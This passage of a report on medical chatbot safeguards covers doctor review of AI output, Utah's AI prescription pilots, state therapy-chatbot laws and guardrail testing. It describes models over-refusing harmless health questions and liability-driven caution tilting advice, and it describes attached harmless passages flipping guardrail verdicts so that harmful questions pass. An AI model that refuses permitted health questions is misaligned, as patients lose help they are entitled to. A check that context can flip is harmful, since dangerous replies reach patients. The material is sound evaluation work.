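| Message to the patient approved, with or without edits (%) | 93.3 | 93.3 | 80.0 |

The filter worked about as well as trained people did, but one conversation in ten contained something that an evaluator considered individual advice. None of these cases was definite. In one, AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed record of their blood pressure. People disagree about where advice begins, and in earlier conversations three raters gave the same label to only 80 percent of replies. An operator that wants to ban medical advice therefore needs to give examples of what counts as advice.

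The comparison does not show that AMIE is better than doctors in a clinic. The people in the comparison groups had no special training in interviewing by text while withholding advice, which doctors normally give as they go. The actors also had no real illness that could get worse while they waited for approval.

### Reviewers' workload and over-trust

Doctors reviewed AMIE's work in about 40 percent less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a doctor who sees six patients an hour could instead review ten cases. That is a useful gain, but doctors' time would still limit how many patients a service can treat. AMIE's notes were also much longer than those people wrote, and reviewers spent effort shortening them.

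A doctor's approval does not guarantee a better result. The reviewers approved 93.3 percent of AMIE's messages, but independent doctors rated the reviewers' decisions favourably in only half of the cases. These doctors usually objected that the reviewer had not edited the notes appropriately. They judged that the reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13. Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewers consistently corrected invented details, and suspect that some disagreements reflect different ideas of what a note is for.

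Reviewers may also come to trust the chatbot too much. A pharmacist who has approved 200 good drafts in a row may only glance at the next one and miss that it says 25 mg instead of 2.5 mg. The AMIE study could not measure how much doctors trust an AI, because the reviewers did not know which notes came from one. They also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than they would be after months of routine work. An operator could measure over-trust by occasionally adding a draft with a known error and recording whether the reviewer notices, as long as no such draft can reach a patient.

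Sending only difficult questions to people reduces their workload. Vedadi and colleagues mention ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India. If it has no answer, it passes the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. This works only if few questions need a person and the chatbot can detect which ones do. The rule system of Lyu and colleagues would have had to send most borderline prompts to a person.

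### Utah's prescriptions with less and less review

Utah is testing whether doctors can safely review fewer of an AI's decisions over time. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an app from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* for Becker's Hospital Review. The service starts at $4.99 a month. The company's description, in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), sets out three stages:

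| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The app prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) gives a slightly different schedule, with one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. In both accounts, doctors review everything at first and only a sample later.

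The app also works partly like a script. It uses photographs of the face and a questionnaire to choose a treatment, but only from those that people have approved in advance. It can choose the wrong treatment but cannot invent a drug or a dose. It recommends creams and similar products, not tablets, and does not cover severe acne.

The app can move to the next stage only if it meets safety targets, including 95 percent agreement with doctors and no serious harm to patients, and the state approves in writing. The agreement target allows five disputed prescriptions in every 100, and it would be a weak test if doctors tended to accept whatever the app suggested. Having two doctors decide independently guards against that better, especially if they choose a treatment before seeing the app's choice.

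The sample in the third stage could easily miss rare errors. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, five of them wrong, and no patient reports a problem. A random 10 percent sample has a 59 percent chance of missing all five. That may be acceptable for a mild acne cream, since a patient with irritated skin can stop using it and contact a doctor, but it would not be acceptable for insulin.

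An earlier Utah pilot shows how doctors may object to such a plan. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for its immediate suspension, objecting that it would authorise refills without the necessary oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answered the concern only for the first phase, because after the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, doctors will check a random sample of about 10 percent, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

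Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* quotes the legal scholar Michelle Mello, who criticises the lack of plans for an independent evaluation of the Doctronic pilot. That seems a serious gap, since the results are supposed to help Utah decide whether to change its laws. Federal law may also limit what the state can allow. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs federal review.

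### Where the law requires a professional

Several US states no longer leave the choice to operators when a chatbot offers therapy. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The laws differ in what they allow professionals to do with AI:

- **Illinois:** Companies may not offer AI therapy unless a licensed professional is involved, according to Newser's *Illinois Is Latest to Balk at AI Therapy 'Horror Stories'* (2025). Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but not to make treatment decisions or communicate with clients.
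- **Maine:** A licensed professional must deliver any therapy offered to the public, the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman explains. Professionals may use AI for administrative and supplementary support only if they take full responsibility for it, according to a tracker by the law firm Orrick.
- **Nevada:** Nobody may use AI as a substitute for professional mental health care or claim that it can provide such care. Violations carry penalties of $15,000, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *states crack down on ai for behavioral health care* (2025).
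- **Colorado:** Since August 2026 the state has prohibited therapy chatbots and restricted how licensed therapists may use AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026).

Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and to protect users' health information, Newsday reports. California's Senate Bill 903 would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice (So, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*, 2026), but the governor vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026).

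A professional's approval may not make a therapy chatbot legal. In Illinois, a therapist who reads and approves every AI-written message might still be using AI to communicate with clients, which the law prohibits. The rules can also affect companies that do not call their product therapy. According to Baker Donelson's *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health*, advertising "24/7 emotional support" to people in Illinois may count as offering AI therapy. A clinic whose chatbot only books appointments probably faces little risk under these laws, unless the chatbot drifts into counselling.

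## What do guardrails miss, and what do they block by mistake?

A guardrail strict enough to catch nearly every dangerous medical question will probably block more ordinary questions than dangerous ones, because ordinary questions are far more common. A lenient guardrail rarely blocks ordinary questions but can miss more than half of the dangerous ones. Adding a second guardrail helps much less if both fail on the same questions.

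### Two filters, the same medical questions

A study published in June 2026 tested guardrails on 1,100 high-risk medical queries, about subjects such as poisoning, overdoses and harm during pregnancy, and on 1,000 harmless questions from US medical exams. Each guardrail checked each question before it reached the chatbot's main model. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small open model from Meta, caught 98.6 percent of the high-risk queries and wrongly blocked 7.4 percent of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation model caught only 46.0 percent but wrongly blocked just 0.2 percent.

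More than half of the questions in this test were high-risk, but a clinic would see a much smaller share. Suppose a clinic's chatbot receives 10,000 questions, 1 percent of them high-risk.

| Per 10,000 questions | Llama Guard 3 1B | OpenAI's moderation model |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk questions blocked (of 100) | 99 | 46 |
| High-risk questions let through | 1 | 54 |
| Ordinary questions blocked (of 9,900) | 733 | 20 |
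| Share of blocks that are correct | 12% | 70% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 7.4 percent, Llama Guard would wrongly block about 730 of the 9,900 ordinary questions, over seven times the total number of dangerous ones. The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on who uses the chatbot. At a poisons helpline where a tenth of the questions were high-risk, about 60 percent of Llama Guard's blocks would be correct.

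The 70 percent for OpenAI's model is uncertain because it is based on only two wrong blocks in 1,000 questions. The actual false-positive rate could plausibly be 0.7 percent, in which case only about 39 percent of its blocks would be correct. Exam questions also differ from what patients write, so both filters' rates could be higher or lower in a clinic.

A filter built for one kind of danger can do better. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a filter from Verily, a health technology company, caught 99.0 percent of mental health crises in the company's own set of 1,800 messages and wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of the other messages. About half of the messages described a crisis, so 99 percent of the flags were right. Only about 7 percent concerned abuse, so the share of correct flags for abuse was lower, at 89 percent, even though the error rates were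 similar. If 1 percent of a clinic's messages described a crisis, about 56 percent of the flags would be right at the crisis error rates reported in the paper.

Programs that check claims have the same problem when errors are rare. In the cardiology study, fewer than half of the flags marked real hallucinations.

### What each mistake means for a patient

When a guardrail wrongly blocks an ordinary question, the person who asked it gets no answer. Llama Guard, for example, blocked a question about which drugs control severe breathing distress in palliative care. A relative caring for a dying person at home might ask the same thing at night. After a standard refusal, the relative might call a nurse, but might also search the web or wait until morning.

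A question that the guardrail misses goes to the main model, which may still refuse it or answer safely. The patient is harmed only if the model also fails and the patient acts on the reply. In the June test, without any filter, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe replies to 1.6 percent of the high-risk queries and Mistral-7B-Instruct to 38.9 percent, so a miss matters much more when the main model is Mistral.

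### Why two filters may not be much better than one

Suppose two filters each miss 10 percent of dangerous questions. Of 1,000 such questions, the first filter lets 100 through. If the filters' errors are independent, the second catches 90 of those, and only 10 questions (1 percent) get past both. If both filters miss the same 100 questions, all 100 still get through.

The June test can show whether a filter's errors are independent of those of the model behind it. OpenAI's moderation model let through 54 percent of the high-risk queries, so if the errors were independent, the share of unsafe replies should have fallen to 54 percent of its former level.

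| Main model | Unsafe replies without a filter (%) | Expected with the moderation model, if errors are independent (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7 | 11.2 | 18.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B, adapted for medicine | 61.8 | 33.4 | 34.0 |

For the two least safe models, the filter worked about as well as expected if the questions it blocked were unrelated to the ones the model would answer unsafely. It made no measurable difference for Llama, apparently because it blocked mostly questions that Llama would have handled safely anyway. An operator with a careful model may therefore gain little from a general filter, even one that catches nearly half of the dangerous questions in a separate test.

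Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is much like checking a claim against a leaflet. Each model disagreed with the majority of 100 human labellers on roughly a third of 1,000 items. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

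Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. People disagreed on many of the items, so the overlap may be smaller for clear-cut medical errors. Choosing better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more.

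Combining different kinds of check seems more promising. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents. Two language models missed the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, while for a set of fixed rules and a language model, the rate was close to what independence predicts.

More filters also mean more wrong blocks if any one of them can stop a message. Two filters that each wrongly block 5 percent of ordinary questions will together block 9.75 percent if their errors are independent, and 5 percent if they always block the same questions. However, independence also helps the filters catch more dangerous messages. An operator can avoid some wrong blocks by letting a second check overrule the first, but the system will then miss any dangerous message that either check misses.

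### Harmless text can change a verdict

Retrieved passages may change a guardrail's verdict on a patient's question if the guardrail checks them together. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful questions, first with each question alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages did not change what the user was asking for, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

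The guardrails' verdicts on questions changed in 10.9 percent of cases on average, ranging from 3 to 24 percent depending on the guardrail. On average, 72 percent of these changes were from right to wrong, meaning that a guardrail that had recognised a harmful question now passed it. When the guardrails checked replies instead, 8.4 percent of verdicts changed. The researchers inspected 150 of those changes by hand and judged 64 percent to be for the worse.

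A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes, and randomly chosen passages also caused them. With 1,569 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the passages were more often beneficial, because they led the guardrails to block fewer of the questions. She et al. suggest that guardrails may associate informative, harmless text with safety.

Simple remedies helped little. Longer reasoning in one guardrail reduced verdict changes by only about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for replies. Telling the guardrails to ignore the passages reduced verdict changes in several cases, but for four of the five guardrails, a larger share of the changes to question verdicts were for the worse.

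A hospital can largely avoid the problem for questions by running the filter on the patient's words alone, before the search. Replies are harder because a check for unsupported claims needs the passages. The hospital could check replies for false statements using the passages, and separately check for dangerous content without them. The study used Wikipedia and general guardrails, so the size of the effect with medical leaflets is unknown.

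### Delay and cost

Guardrails that reason before deciding take much longer than those that only return a label. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a guardrail that writes out why a message might be safe and why it might be unsafe took 0.664 seconds per message, while a version without reasoning took 0.067 seconds. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a reasoning guardrail took about 10 seconds and a label-only one took 0.068 seconds. The label-only one was also more accurate on replies.

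The delay also depends on when the check runs. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for checking a reply once at the end, after each sentence while the model waits, or after each sentence while the model keeps writing. The average reply in the paper has 160 word fragments in 16 short pieces, and one check takes 0.036 seconds. The table assumes the model writes 50 fragments per second, so the reply takes 3.2 seconds without checks. The second row applies the same formulas to a check as slow as the 0.664-second one.

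| Time per check | One check at the end | Check each piece, model waits | Check each piece, model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.036 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 0.664 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 13.8 seconds | 10.8 seconds |

If the software quickly checks each piece of a reply separately, the patient can start reading after about a quarter of a second instead of waiting for the whole reply. But the patient may then act on an early sentence before the software blocks a later one, and checking sentences one at a time can't reveal that the whole reply leaves out an urgent warning. For advice on medicines, checking the complete reply seems worth a three-second wait.

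A fast first check, like the one in *ECHO*, reduces how often a slower check has to run. In the example of 10,000 questions, Llama Guard would flag about 830. The slower check would run only on those, about a twelfth of the total, and could release many of the ordinary questions among them.

### When models refuse harmless health questions

Even without a separate filter, a model may refuse a question it should answer. Researchers call this over-refusal. To measure it, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *Health-ORSC-Bench*, a collection of 31,920 health prompts. They had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones that still sound suspicious, and kept those that at least four of seven moderation models classified as harmless. They then gave the prompts to 30 models without a system prompt.

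The table shows refusal rates on the 1,000 hardest prompts. The researchers chose these because at least ten of the 30 models had refused them, so the rates are high by design and are a poor guide to how often the models refuse ordinary health questions.

| Model | All hard prompts refused (%) | Biological or chemical harm (%) | Self-harm (%) | Unqualified medical advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
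| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1 | 83.5 | 36.6 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9 | 20.7 | 39.4 | 52.7 |
| Meditron-7B, adapted for medicine | 6.9 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Models that seldom refuse can differ widely in how safe and useful their answers are. Qwen-Max gave a safe and at least partly useful answer to about 70 percent of the hard prompts, but it was worse than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models at refusing truly harmful ones. Meditron also seldom refused, but it gave safe and at least partly useful answers less than 10 percent of the time.

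The refusal rates have two weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. GPT-5 had high rates of both refusals and useful answers, so the search probably counted some replies that began with a refusal and then helped. Some of the prompts are also not obviously harmless. In one, the user asks for a way to reinterpret the colours in skin images so that they support an "illusory" story about a mole, and 15 models refused, as a dermatologist might have.

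Researchers disagree about whether safer models must also refuse more harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which safety and over-refusal were strongly correlated (0.878). But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found essentially no correlation (−0.099) between safety violations and over-refusal among 72 models that controlled a simulated care robot. On average, the models refused 11.9 percent of harmless instructions. The robot's harmless instructions may have been easier to tell from harmful ones than the requests in the earlier benchmark. If so, the trade-off applies to borderline questions but not to most of what patients ask.

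### Cautious advice that still changes treatment

Developers' restrictions on a chatbot can also influence care when it neither refuses to answer nor says anything dangerous. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, tested this at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. When patients booked a visit online with a participating doctor, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half a link to a health chatbot. The analysis covers 11,666 visits.

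The chatbot usually added a caution when it mentioned medicines but rarely when it discussed tests. It attached a caution to 87.6 percent of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8 percent of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. When it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5 percent of the time. It usually brought up tests itself, mentioning them in 58 percent of its replies, although patients mentioned them in fewer than 9 percent of their messages.

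The doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. Patients who received the link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, from about 87 percent, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from about 23 percent. Only 17 percent of them used the chatbot, so the estimated effect on those who did is about six times as large, or a 27-point drop in the likelihood of a prescription and a 16-point rise in the likelihood of a test. Total spending did not change measurably.

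Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability. A developer takes a legal risk if its chatbot recommends a harmful drug, but patients and hospitals pay for an unnecessary test. Under OpenAI's published guidelines at the time, models were not supposed to give definitive medical advice, and one stated aim was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. Six other models showed the same pattern. They recommended tests without caution in 92 to 99 percent of mentions, and medicines without caution in 10 to 56 percent.

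That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiment did not compare chatbots with and without restrictions. Caution about antibiotics also makes medical sense in a country where doctors overprescribe them. The researchers do not say whether patients were better or worse off, since some of the missing prescriptions may have been necessary and some of the extra tests useless. In a survey that only 13 percent of patients answered, 84.5 percent of those with the link said they would fully follow the doctor's advice, compared with about 90 percent of those without it.

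An ordinary guardrail test would have missed all of this because each reply was probably acceptable by itself. The tilt appears only when someone counts the recommendations across hundreds of replies.

### Block the question, or answer part of it?

Someone who asks a pharmacy's chatbot how many paracetamol tablets are too many may be a parent, a person who has taken extra tablets for toothache, or a person thinking about suicide. A strict filter blocks the question for all three.

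Supporters of strict blocking can point out that the chatbot cannot tell these people apart, and that one detailed answer to the wrong person could be fatal. A fixed refusal is also predictable, but a model asked to give only the safe part of an answer may give too much. The clinicians who wrote rules for mental health replies accepted more mistaken blocks for similar reasons.

But a block can harm the person with toothache, who may need urgent treatment even if they feel well. A useful partial answer would tell everyone to stay within the dose on the packet, to get urgent medical help after taking more even without symptoms, and to call a crisis line if they are thinking of harming themselves. It doesn't need to say how many tablets are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues add that people who are refused repeatedly may turn to less reliable sources, though they did not measure how often this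 happens.

Developers can train models to give safe partial answers instead of bare refusals. In OpenAI's method, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the model's reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. If both run from 0 to 1, a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might get 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and a safe partial answer 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so training favors the partial answer.

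The June test shows how much useful guidance a strict filter can block. Putting Llama Guard in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut unsafe replies from 1.6 to 0.1 percent, but it also cut the score for safe and useful guidance from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. The filter stopped nearly every high-risk question before the model could explain the danger or suggest help. The same filter was much more worthwhile in front of Mistral, where it prevented unsafe replies to almost 39 percent of the questions.

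For the paracetamol question, a partial answer written in advance by a pharmacist seems better than a bare refusal or a generated reply. The filter can still recognise the question, then show the pharmacist's text instead of its standard refusal. Strict blocking makes more sense for requests that have no legitimate purpose in a pharmacy's chatbot, such as how to poison someone.

### What an operator should measure

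Before launch, an operator should test the complete chatbot with both dangerous questions written by clinicians and ordinary questions from real patients, because results for a single filter are weak evidence of what a patient will receive.

| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | Count the dangerous questions that get past every filter and the main model |
| Patients turned away | Count ordinary questions that end in a block, a refusal or an answer too vague to use |
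| Shared failures | For each pair of filters, compare the questions both miss with the number that independence predicts |
| Effect of retrieved text | Run each filter with and without the passages and count changed verdicts, which requires no labels |
| Delay | Record typical and slowest response times with all checks running |
| Tilt of the advice | Count how often replies recommend tests, medicines or a visit, and how often they add a caution |

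Finding no failures, as in Woebot's trial, does not rule them out. If 100 dangerous questions produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent. The operator should also decide in advance whether passing a question to a person counts as a success, because Yang found that this choice alone reversed five conclusions.

After launch, staff should review samples of blocked and unblocked messages. They can find false alarms among the blocked messages, and compare those messages with all traffic to check whether the share of dangerous questions matches the estimate. Misses are harder to find. A random sample of 200 questions that OpenAI's model let through would have a one in three chance of containing none of the 54 dangerous ones. Staff can find more misses by also reviewing messages the filter almost blocked, complaints, and conversations that ended in an emergency referral.

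It also helps to record what patients do after a block, such as rewording the question, calling the clinic or leaving. The operator should log which version of each model handled every message and repeat the tests when a version changes. A supplier may change the version without notice. In 50 of the 112 batches in Yang's test, one service used a different version from the one requested.
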